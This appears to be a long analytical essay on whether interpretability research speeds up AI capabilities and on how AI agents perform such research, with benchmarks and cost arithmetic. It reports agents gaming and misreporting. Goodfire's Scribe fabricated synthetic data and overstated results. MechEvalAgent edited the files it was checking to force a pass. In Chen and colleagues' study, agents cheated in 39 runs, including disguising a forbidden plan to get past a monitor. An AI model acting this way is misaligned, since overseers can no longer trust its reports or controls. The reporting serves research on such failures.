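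Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing a model's thinking at other levels of detail. One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less in future. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is a series of incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, in which investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

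These decisions are modest evidence that the spillover from full decomposition was small. If the method had given Anthropic or Google a clear lead in performance, they would probably have expanded their work on it. But Lindsey attributes the change to the growing need for safety work, not to a lack of commercial results, and other teams at either company could be using the same methods without announcing it.

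The update also weakens Potts's complaint that interpretability had no success story in safety. Anthropic now uses its interpretability team's work to investigate incidents and publicly explain their causes. So far, safety uses and small efficiency gains have arrived at about the same time. Soares expected serious capability improvements to come first, but he was describing a level of understanding the field has not reached.

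Interpretability tools may be improving again. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that most neurons in large language models stand for a single central concept. In preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. Several people at OpenAI greeted the result as historic, while some interpretability researchers were much less impressed. Mowshowitz considers it important but warns that the 90% figure isn't directly comparable to an earlier estimate of 1.7%.

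In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose readable neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output, and used them without further training. The neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons this way saves the cost of training a dictionary or collecting labels, which is useful for audits but would not by itself raise a model's scores. Cammarata's claim offers a future test of the tech tree argument. If researchers can soon read most of a large model and still can't improve it, the link between understanding and capability is weaker than the argument assumes.

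### Does narrow safety work spill over less?

Some of the 2023 critics wanted researchers to study only what bears directly on safety, such as a model's values. They argued that if capability improvements are easier to find than safety improvements, a broad search will mostly turn up capability improvements. They contrasted Anthropic's work on understanding transformers in general, which inspired H3 and Hyena, with a smaller group's work on how networks represent values, which led to an early form of steering by adding vectors. The critics saw this kind of steering mainly as a safety technique.

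Two examples are limited evidence, and other teams have since used steering outside safety to translate code, shorten reasoning and improve answers in languages other than English. Those gains are small or narrow, but they show that a method developed for a safety question can be applied to other tasks as easily as a description of a circuit can.

It seems to matter more whether the safety problem is also a commercial problem. False claims, wrong answers and strange behaviour after training make a model less useful, so a tool that reduces them helps both safety and sales. The faults behind Claude's Russian replies are an example. Detecting that a model knows it is being tested, or is hiding its intentions, does much less for a company's products. Anthropic's new priorities include both types of problem. Monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words should spill over very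 little, while finding the causes of unwanted behaviour could help engineers build better models.

Avoiding every project with commercial value would be a bad rule, because companies are much more likely to adopt safety tools that also improve their products. It would also exclude some of the most urgent safety problems. Narrow work can also prevent important discoveries. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the examples of Newton and Darwin. Neither could have predicted how his theory would change the world before he had it, and a requirement to show results within ten years might have kept him from looking. The DeepMind team's compromise is to explore for a limited time in a setting that is likely to be useful, then check what was learned on a measurable task. This check helps researchers avoid fooling themselves but does little to prevent spillover, because other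 people can also learn from the task how to use the finding.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Even a finding that clearly improved a model may have had little effect if someone else was about to make it. Suppose a company spends $100 million a month on running its models, and a safety researcher's finding cuts this by 20%. The company saves $20 million a month, or $1.2 billion over five years. But if an ordinary engineer would have made the same discovery six months later, the company would have had most of that saving anyway. The finding is worth only the first six months:

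value = share saved × monthly cost × months gained = 0.2 × $100 million × 6 = $120 million

This is a tenth of the five-year figure. If the company's spending doubles every year, the six months are worth about $143 million. A finding's value depends as much on the time gained as on the size of the saving. If a finding saves only 5% but nobody else would have made it for four years, it is worth $240 million at constant spending.

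With costs 20% lower, the company gets 25% more output for the same money. If ordinary engineering halves the cost of running a given model every year, it takes just under four months to achieve the same 20% cut. The company is therefore about four months ahead on cost, a lead that lasts half a year.

The effect lasts longer if the company spends the saving on research. If the 20% cut also applied to the computing used for experiments, six months' budget would pay for seven and a half months of experiments at the old price. The company would be six weeks ahead if research progressed in proportion to the number of experiments. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because some research depends on people or on waiting for results.

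In the best-documented cases, StreamingLLM and H3, interpretability research seems to have brought the improvements only slightly sooner, because other work was already leading in the same direction. This is to be expected, since many teams are already looking for valuable savings. An interpretability finding would have a much larger effect if it led engineers to an improvement they were not looking for and could not easily find by experiment. No published finding has clearly done this so far.

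The same reasoning applies to people. Some academics who take up interpretability would otherwise have worked directly on capabilities. If their interpretability papers improve models less than the papers they would have written instead, the move slows capabilities down. Supporters of a large academic field made this argument in 2023. No one has measured how often this happens, but safety-motivated interpretability could even slow capabilities down overall.

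### Biases in the record

Published papers probably exaggerate the influence of interpretability on new methods. Researchers like to present a design as the result of an insight, and they can write that part of the paper after an experiment has worked. An author who cites a study of circuits may have read it before designing the method, or may have found it afterward while looking for an explanation. Terms such as "circuit" also appear in the names of compression methods that use only gradient scores. Researchers rarely publish attempts to use interpretability that didn't improve anything, though Gupta's compression experiments are an exception. Lists of successes like Potts's therefore don't show how many attempts researchers made.

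Other biases hide real spillovers. Companies keep many of their efficiency methods secret and are guarding them more closely. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into restricted computing environments to protect its "algorithmic secrets". The company also says it assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. It evidently makes such advances, but outsiders can't tell whether interpretability contributed to any of them. Mathur also describes dozens of technical staff moving from training and inference teams to safety work, with more than 100 others to follow. These engineers take what they know with them, and could bring safety findings back if they return.

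Faster debugging leaves even fewer traces. If an engineer uses a probe to find a fault in a training run and fixes it the same afternoon, no paper will credit the probe. Educational benefits are also hard to measure. University courses have used early articles on what image networks learn, and these articles may have made some engineers better at their jobs without leading to a citation. Safety researchers disagreed about this in 2023, and some doubted that such articles taught anything an engineer needs.

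If safety researchers followed the advice to withhold risky findings, they didn't publish the findings most likely to improve models, and the public record understates what interpretability can do. A withheld finding would not have caused much spillover if it stayed inside a small trusted group, but inside an AI company, such a group may work next to the people who train the models.

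## How well do AI agents do interpretability research today?

People designed nearly all the experiments described so far, but they can run only so many. Interpretability research should suit AI agents unusually well. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, calls it a "dream problem" for them, because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and an agent can often check a claim about part of a model by switching that part off. Recent tests suggest that agents run these experiments well but often misinterpret the results.

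### How an agent studies one attention head

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent that works out what each part of a known circuit does. It runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model. One of the circuits it analyzes is the Mary and John circuit that broke easily under pruning. That circuit completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something.

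The agent studies one attention head at a time. It starts with 20 prompts of this kind and measurements of where the head attends and which tokens the residual stream favours. It uses these to propose three to five explanations, for example that the head copies the name of the person who isn't acting, and then writes new prompts to test them. In one prompt, Sarah talks to Michael instead of giving him something, to test whether the head responds only to verbs of giving. In another, a company sends a proposal to a client, to test whether the head needs people's names.

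The agent can measure the head's attention on these prompts. It can also replace the head's output on one prompt with its output on another and check how the model's answer changes. If the head copies names, inserting its output from the prompt about Sarah and Michael should make "Michael" more likely. The agent then revises its explanations and plans more experiments until it settles on a description. On average, this took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

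Other agents also choose what to explain. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) combines a loop like this one with a second loop, in which an agent writes sets of prompts and uses the resulting activations to find features worth explaining.

### Finding one feature among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten agents search for features. Each agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese, cats or tax filing, and must submit the one SAE feature that best represents it, out of 131,072 for a given layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent can run up to 64 texts at a time and see which features the texts activate most, or how strongly they activate features it names. The benchmark has 20 tasks covering 17 concepts, three of which appear at two layers. Each agent attempted every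 task three times.

The researchers compared each submission with a reference feature, taken from the public catalogue Neuronpedia or selected by a standard expert procedure. They computed three scores and averaged them. The rank score measures how prominent the feature is on texts about the concept:

rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp)

Here r_f is the submitted feature's average position when all the features are ordered by activation, and r_exp is the reference feature's. The selectivity score is

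selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2·AUROC − 1)

where AUROC is the probability that a random text about the concept activates the feature more than a random control text does. For the steering score, the researchers added the feature's direction to the model's activations, and GPT-4o rated from 0 to 4 how much of the concept appeared in the answers:

steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

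T_f is the average rating with steering, T_base without it, and T_random with a random vector of the same length. If these are 2.5, 0 and 0.5, the score is 50.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
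| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The top three agents are too close to rank with confidence. All ten score well below the reference, but the overall score exaggerates the gap. More than two fifths of Kimi K3's deficit comes from the rank score, where the reference gets 100 by definition, and rank is a poor guide to usefulness. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol once chose a feature with an average position of 643, compared with 13 for the reference, so its rank score was 4. Yet this feature separated Portuguese from the control texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference (88.75 against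 85.00). The reference's selectivity is also high partly because the researchers had used the evaluation texts to check most of its features.

The benchmark is also small and covers one model from 2024. Agents only had to pick a single feature from an existing dictionary for a concept they were given. That is much easier than deciding what to look for in a new model.

### What the steering gap means

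Steering is the most relevant of the three scores for improving models, because it tests whether a finding can be used to change a model as intended. Amplifying a feature that responds only to one concept may still fail to make the model produce that concept.

During the search, the agents could only read activations. The researchers tested steering after each agent had submitted its feature, so the low scores show that agents can't reliably predict from activations which feature will steer well. They might do much better if they could try steering and keep what works. Taking the best of Grok 4.6's three attempts at each task raises its steering score from 31.47 to 46.00, more than halfway to the reference. This is somewhat optimistic, because the best attempts are chosen using the same test prompts that produce the score.

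However, the steering score does not measure damage to the answers. For property listings, agents found two features that steered more than twice as strongly as the reference feature, but one made 32.5% of the outputs unusable and the other 52.5%. On the 13 tasks where every agent submitted something other than the reference feature at least once, these alternatives broke between 21% and 32% of outputs, depending on the agent. GPT-4o gave the steered answers only about 1 out of 4 for following the user's instruction, so no developer could deploy changes like these.

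Agents are therefore closer to building detectors than to building interventions. A detector can be enough for some gains, such as saving compute by stopping a chain of reasoning once the answer is right.

### Misread measurements

Some agents designed a good experiment and then misread the results. In one run, Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate feature for Portuguese on the same short story in three languages. The activation was 3.81 for Portuguese, 1.19 for Spanish and 4.50 for English. A feature for Portuguese shouldn't activate most strongly on English, but Opus 5 submitted the feature anyway, and it received a steering score of zero.

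GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that represents clinical symptoms, and it sensibly tested its candidate on a patient history that mentioned none. The feature activated at 70.25 on this text, which suggests that it detected the style of medical notes. GLM-5.2 dismissed this activation as negligible in its report. When the researchers steered Gemma with the feature and asked it to introduce itself, Gemma described itself as a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes.

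Opus 5 did much better when looking for a cat feature. It found a feature that activated at 32.92 on a sentence about a cat, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which gave activations of 44.00 and 24.54. It concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and chose the reference feature instead, which activated at 1.27 and 0.00 on those phrases.

Running more tests did not always lead to a better choice. Kimi K3 came first after testing an average of 32 features on 39 texts per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tested 67 features on 83 texts and scored 59.57 overall.

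### Why matching published explanations can mislead

Researchers often test an agent by checking whether it reproduces a published result. Haklay and colleagues tested one on six circuit analyses, all of fairly old models, from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B. They used GPT-5 to match the agent's descriptions to those in the papers. The agent did fairly well, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of measurements and wrote its explanation in one pass did about as well.

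One problem with grading agents against published explanations is that the explanations may be wrong or incomplete. One paper labelled an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose points for disagreeing with the paper.

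An agent may also know the answer already. When asked about the Mary and John circuit, Claude Opus 4.1 listed its heads and their roles without running any experiments. To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its measurements with randomly shuffled ones. Its performance fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled. Memory therefore can't explain all of the agent's performance, but with less shuffling, the agent could have been using either its memory or the remaining signal.

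Comparing final answers also gives no credit for good method, so an agent that reaches the right answer by ruling out several alternatives gets the same score as one that guesses it.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers first exchange the weights that determine where two heads attend (KQ), and separately those that determine what they copy (OV). The distance between the heads is

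dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much each exchange changes the probabilities of the next token. The agent has sorted the heads into groups with similar functions, and a standard measure called the silhouette score checks whether the distances support this sorting. For each head it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head fits better in another group.

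Groupings from the published papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on the five circuits tested, and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average scores ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, so it usually did better than chance but worse than the human researchers. On one circuit, its best run scored 0.30, while the published grouping scored 0.16. A researcher could therefore run the agent several times and keep the most coherent result.

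However, the test checks only which heads belong together, so an agent could sort every head correctly and still describe every group wrongly. The test might be useful for compression, since one of two interchangeable heads may be redundant, but Haklay and colleagues don't try this.

Automatic scores for descriptions also have problems. The LessWrong post *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that 19 of 50 automatic explanations of Gemma-2 features failed when people checked them. The post's agent, built to fix these failures, only matched the automatic score of Delphi, the existing tool that had produced the explanations. Human experts scored lower than both, which suggests that the score doesn't measure what experts look for in an explanation.

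### Agents that are too optimistic

Goodfire's researchers use agents every day and describe similar problems in *You and Your Research Agent* (2025). Their agent, Scribe, works in a notebook, so it can rerun single steps without reloading a large model. Given a model of DNA, an SAE and the genome of a bacterium, Scribe found a feature for ribosomal RNA that people had already found. In another trial, it identified a direction that could be used to prune an image model's weights and reduce unwanted memorization. Agents' findings rarely suggest a change to a model, as this one does, but Goodfire gives no figures for the effect or for the model's accuracy afterwards.

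Scribe was also biased towards positive results. When a bug kept it from getting real results, it sometimes generated synthetic data instead. It described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" and accepted 100% accuracy that came from an error in its own code. Goodfire found that a second AI model could catch some of these mistakes, and expected many to disappear as models improved. At the time, though, the need for human review was the main limit on how many experiments agents could usefully run.

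### Checking research by running its code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tried to automate some of this checking. Their system, MechEvalAgent, reads an interpretability study, reruns its code and tests whether the findings extend to new data or models. They applied it to 20 studies by agents and 10 by people. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility problem, and 80% had at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. The human studies had faults too, including missing code and a notebook that wouldn't open.

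In the worst example, an agent trying to replicate the Mary and John circuit concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. But the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that on its own it slightly favoured the wrong name. The researchers suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. Another agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts.

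MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found and reported 51 others. It agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of judgements, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run code. It usually checked an agent's study in less than half an hour, while people took 2.2 hours per study on average. These figures are encouraging but not independent, because the reviewers were three of the paper's authors. Only one of them checked each study, and some disagreements were about matters such as whether repeated code counts as redundant.

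The checker also needs to be checked, because in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was evaluating to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, which presents the same system, argues that automation won't advance the field unless evaluation is at least partly automated too, and that researchers don't yet have the tools to evaluate the evaluators.

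### Good engineering, rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credits and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

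The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault themselves. In a survey before the tests, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

One question was about the structure and control of a language model's personas. The other was how to detect when new data falls outside what a model for tabular data can handle. For the second question, the agent looked for useful signals inside the model. It tested six statistics, found that none helped, and concluded that internal signals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, objected that this conclusion was "a huge leap". The agent's own final review had raised the same objection, but the agent submitted the paper anyway.

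Both agents gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and used less than half of their model credits. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

Both Scribe and these agents treated weak evidence as conclusive, Scribe when the results were favorable and these agents when they were unfavorable. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and the agents readily dropped attractive claims.

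Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own answers to the questions. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models.

### Which skills does an efficiency gain need?

Once someone has an idea for using a finding, most of the remaining work is the kind that agents do well. Suppose a team knows that a few attention heads retrieve facts from long inputs. To save memory, the team has to work out how many heads need a full cache, how many recent tokens the others should keep, and how much each setting reduces accuracy. An agent can test the different settings and compare the scores.

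In *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), coding agents worked toward a fixed target. They repeatedly rewrote methods for making predictions from tables, trying to make them both accurate and easy for a language model to understand. One resulting method was nearly as accurate as the best existing method, and a language model could answer more than four times as many questions about it, counting only questions the agents hadn't seen. These methods are much simpler than the inside of a language model, so the result is better evidence about how agents work than about interpretability.

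It still takes judgement to see that a finding could make models more efficient. After measurements revealed retrieval heads, someone had to think of using them to shrink the cache, and someone had to notice that a copying circuit could inspire a new layer. Agents may be able to make such connections, but these tests provide little evidence that they can do so reliably.

Telling whether a saving is real also takes judgement. An agent that trusted ShortGPT's average score, for example, would have missed the collapse in the pruned model's summaries. People can reduce this risk by choosing the tests before the agent starts, including a comparison with randomly chosen heads or layers and some tasks that require long answers.

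However, an agent with good enough tests may not need the interpretability finding, just as DuoAttention's optimizer didn't need an explanation of what any head did.

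## What changes when agents run interpretability research at industrial scale?

Research agents still often misread their results, but AI companies now run them in very large numbers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and that about 30,000 agents were working at once on one platform. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models for the ratings. People still supervised the work, and the figures don't show how much of it was interpretability.

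Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of agents, because some steps still need people. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder. If agents do a share p of a project s times as fast and people do the rest at the old pace, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do 90% of the work (p = 0.9) 100 times faster than people (s = 100), the research speeds up by a factor of about 9. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't raise that factor above 10 unless people handed over more of the work.

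People will probably first give agents the work that a test can check. An engineer can verify that a change makes a model 10% faster by running the model and timing it. Checking a claim about what a group of attention heads does takes longer, and experts may still disagree.

### An agent that repaired a model

The clearest published case of an agent examining a model's internals and then improving the model is from November 2026. MIT researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open Alibaba model with 0.8 billion weights. Astra could analyse and change the weights in Python and run the small model on practice questions for up to 50 rounds. It used no gradients or ordinary training. The researchers call this method weight-space programming.

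According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* (2026), the small model tended to repeat itself, and 85 of its first 96 practice answers hit the 32,768-token limit. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that the feed-forward steps in layers 15 and 19 were adding to the residual stream. It weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K. The share of answers cut off in the mathematics test fell from 93% to 33.1%, so the repaired model also wastes less computation. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business site Инк.

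Astra diagnosed the problem before repairing it and used the diagnosis to decide where to edit, which most pruning methods don't do. But the repair removed an obstacle and didn't teach the model any mathematics. When the team tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops, the best edit raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment with Astra and found an even smaller repair. Changing 1,023 values in layer 23 raised the MATH-500 score from 8.35% to 37.80%. The edited model also gained 20.10 points on a set of science problems and 12.18 points on following instructions, which would be expected if the edit mainly lets it finish its answers. Of two more searches on the same model, one changed almost 2 million values and gained 27.30 points, and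 the other changed about 1 million and gained 5.00.

If Astra had worked out exactly what causes the loops, its repairs should be more alike than they are. Probably many edits can break the loop, and Astra finds one partly by trial and error. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises the same worry about weight editing in general, that a model may improve a benchmark score by searching for an edit that works without understanding why it does.

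Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming*, argues that a fixed procedure can make such repairs without an agent. For reasoning loops, Yao's software records a model's activations in eight practice runs and computes a direction d that separates repetitive reasoning from normal reasoning. It adds a multiple of d to w, the output weights for the token that ends the reasoning:

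w ← w + γd, with Qᵀd = 0

The columns of Q are average directions of normal reasoning, so the condition keeps the edit from disturbing them. The edit makes the model more likely to stop when it starts repeating itself. On programming problems with a tight length limit, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights solved 84.2% after this edit, 14.6 points more than with a simple rule that cuts the reasoning short, and used 23.4% fewer tokens. The usual advantage is smaller. Yao's average was 75.4% across the three practice subsets, out of five, that passed the method's own checks.

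Yao's result is better evidence for interpretability than for agents, because the procedure relies on measured activations but needs no agent to interpret them. In a test of choosing the right type of repair, the procedure was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a language model with 27 billion weights. That model is much weaker than Astra, so the result doesn't show that the procedure would beat Astra.

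Published interpretability research may also have helped Astra repair Qwen by serving as training data. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* (2026) that Astra's abilities probably emerged because it had trained on similar experiments that people had run earlier. If he is right, interpretability papers helped improve Qwen in a way that citations don't record.

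No published case shows that interpretability research by agents has made a leading model cheaper or more capable. The evidence here all comes from models thousands of times smaller than Astra. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit weights, finds that agents can't yet compress large language models without seriously damaging their other abilities. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help* (2026) cites a study in which agents edited image classifiers on request and lowered their accuracy by three to four percentage points.

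### Agents go where the score is

Astra could look for a repair because it had practice questions with known answers. Much of what automated research has achieved elsewhere also depended on having a way to check results. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work overnight on the training setup of a small GPT-2 model, which he had spent months tuning by hand. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that the agent found adjustments he had missed, including some that affect one another. Karpathy concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever an objective measure exists, but he doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to goals that are harder to measure.

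Speed, memory use and loss are well suited to automated search by agents because a program can score them thousands of times without supervision, but there is no comparably reliable score for how well we understand a model.

Safety goals can still attract automated search if somebody builds the tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of bad behaviour with public benchmarks, such as deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the fault out of a small open model. An agent repeats these steps for up to 48 hours:

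1. It reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of what the other agents have tried.
2. It proposes a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. A separate monitor reads the code and rejects forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. An evaluator scores the model and posts the result for all the agents.

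On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

A model that improves from 60% to 90% closes 0.75 of the gap to 100%. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The evaluator disqualifies methods that clearly reduce performance on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

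The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, according to the technology site Diario TI. They also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For deception, the figures are 85% for the agents and 20% for ideas from human researchers, according to Anthropic's own summary. The comparison favours the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

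A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In other runs, agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The rate is low, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating.

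Most of the successful methods were ordinary training techniques. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own better answers. On jailbreaks, however, the agents combined safety training with edits to the "refusal direction", a direction in the activations that interpretability researchers had identified in 2024 as controlling whether a model refuses a request. The agents found the idea in the literature and kept it because it raised the score. An agent told to save memory could search the same literature for attention sinks and retrieval heads.

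Chen and colleagues worry that safety research will fall behind for a related reason. The most serious faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each test takes days too, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

Some researchers are also trying to make agents optimize for human understanding. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), one agent writes the weights of a small network to make it perform well, and a second agent judges whether a person could understand each change. The researchers also check whether a language model can accurately describe the finished network in a short text. This is promising, but an agent that tries to satisfy a judge for long enough may learn to produce explanations that only look clear.

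### Why cheap testing matters more than extra findings

Agents could raise the spillover from interpretability by producing more findings or by testing more of them for practical use. The number of gains is

gains = findings × share tried × success rate

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the figures in the table are invented. A "gain" is a finding that makes a model cheaper or better.

| | Findings a month | Share tried | Success rate | Gains a month |
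|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 5% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Agents, same success rate | 200 | 100% | 10% | 20 |
| Agents, lower success rate | 200 | 100% | 1% | 2 |

In the second row, gains rise 200-fold because agents make 10 times as many findings and try all of them instead of 5%, a 20-fold increase. If agents made more findings but people still tried only 5% of them, there would be one gain a month. If people still made 20 findings and agents tried them all, there would be two.

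The third row is more realistic because people don't choose what to try at random. Suppose the 10 most promising of the 200 findings still succeed 10% of the time, and the other 190 succeed 0.5% of the time. Testing all 200 then produces 1 + 0.95, or about two, gains a month, an overall success rate of about 1%. That is about twice as many gains as testing only the top 10, but it takes 20 times as many trials.

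Testing many methods to find a few that work is worthwhile only if trials are cheap, and on small models they are. Chen and colleagues estimate that each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost at most $960, or about $6.40 for each of the roughly 150 methods they scored, not counting GPU time. If 1% of methods produced a gain, each gain would take about 50 hours of training on one GPU and $640 in agent time, which is what a human researcher would earn in a little over four hours.

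However, agents don't make large models cheaper to test. A saving that works in a model with 2 billion weights still needs a trial on a leading model, and a company can afford only a limited number of those trials, so findings that work in small models may have to wait for one.

Agents can also test old findings at low cost. If researchers have published 20 findings a month for five years and 5% have been tried, 1,140 remain untried. At a 1% success rate, agents testing all of these would find about 11 gains. Researchers can't prevent this by stopping publication now, because the papers are already out.

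### What if agents speed up everything else too?

The same agents would also speed up direct work on capabilities. Suppose, again with invented figures, that direct research produces 10 gains a month without agents and 100 with them. Without agents, interpretability's 0.1 gains a month are about 1% of the total. With agents, its share is about 2% if it produces 2 gains a month, and about 17% if it produces 20.

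If interpretability accounts for 2% of total progress, it remains a minor contributor even though its output has grown 20-fold. At 17%, it makes total progress 20% faster than direct research alone, which would be a substantial gain. The difference between these shares depends almost entirely on the success rate, the figure with the least evidence.

Counting gains also overstates the effect, because faster direct research means somebody else makes the same discovery sooner. If direct research becomes ten times as fast, a six-month lead shrinks to about 18 days, and the saving from that lead falls from $120 million to $12 million. A 200-fold rise in the number of gains then raises their total value only 20-fold, and a 20-fold rise only doubles it.

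This reduction applies only to gains that direct research would have reached anyway. Some faults may be hard to find by trying changes and watching the score, for example if the repair needs several edits that do nothing separately. Interpretability would keep its full value for those faults. Karpathy's experiment is a reason to doubt that they are so hard to find, though, because his agent used ordinary search to find adjustments that affect one another.

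### The best of a thousand useless edits

A search that tries everything also produces false discoveries. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits to a model, none of which does anything useful, and scores each on a benchmark. Scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. About half the edits will appear to help a little, and the luckiest will appear to help a lot. For 1,000 independent scores with a normal distribution, the highest is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean:

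3.24 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 points

If an agent tests 1,000 useless edits and reports only the best result, it will report a gain of about 1.6 points when the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With 10 useless edits the apparent gain would be about 0.8 points, and with a million about 2.4. A standard deviation of 0.5 points is optimistic. On a 500-question test, chance can produce one of up to 2.2 points, and the best of 1,000 useless edits could then appear to gain about 7 points.

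Scoring the winning edit once on fresh questions removes the false gain. The edit won by luck on the first set, and that luck doesn't carry over, so its expected gain on the second set is zero. It has only about a 2% chance of appearing to gain a full point on those questions.

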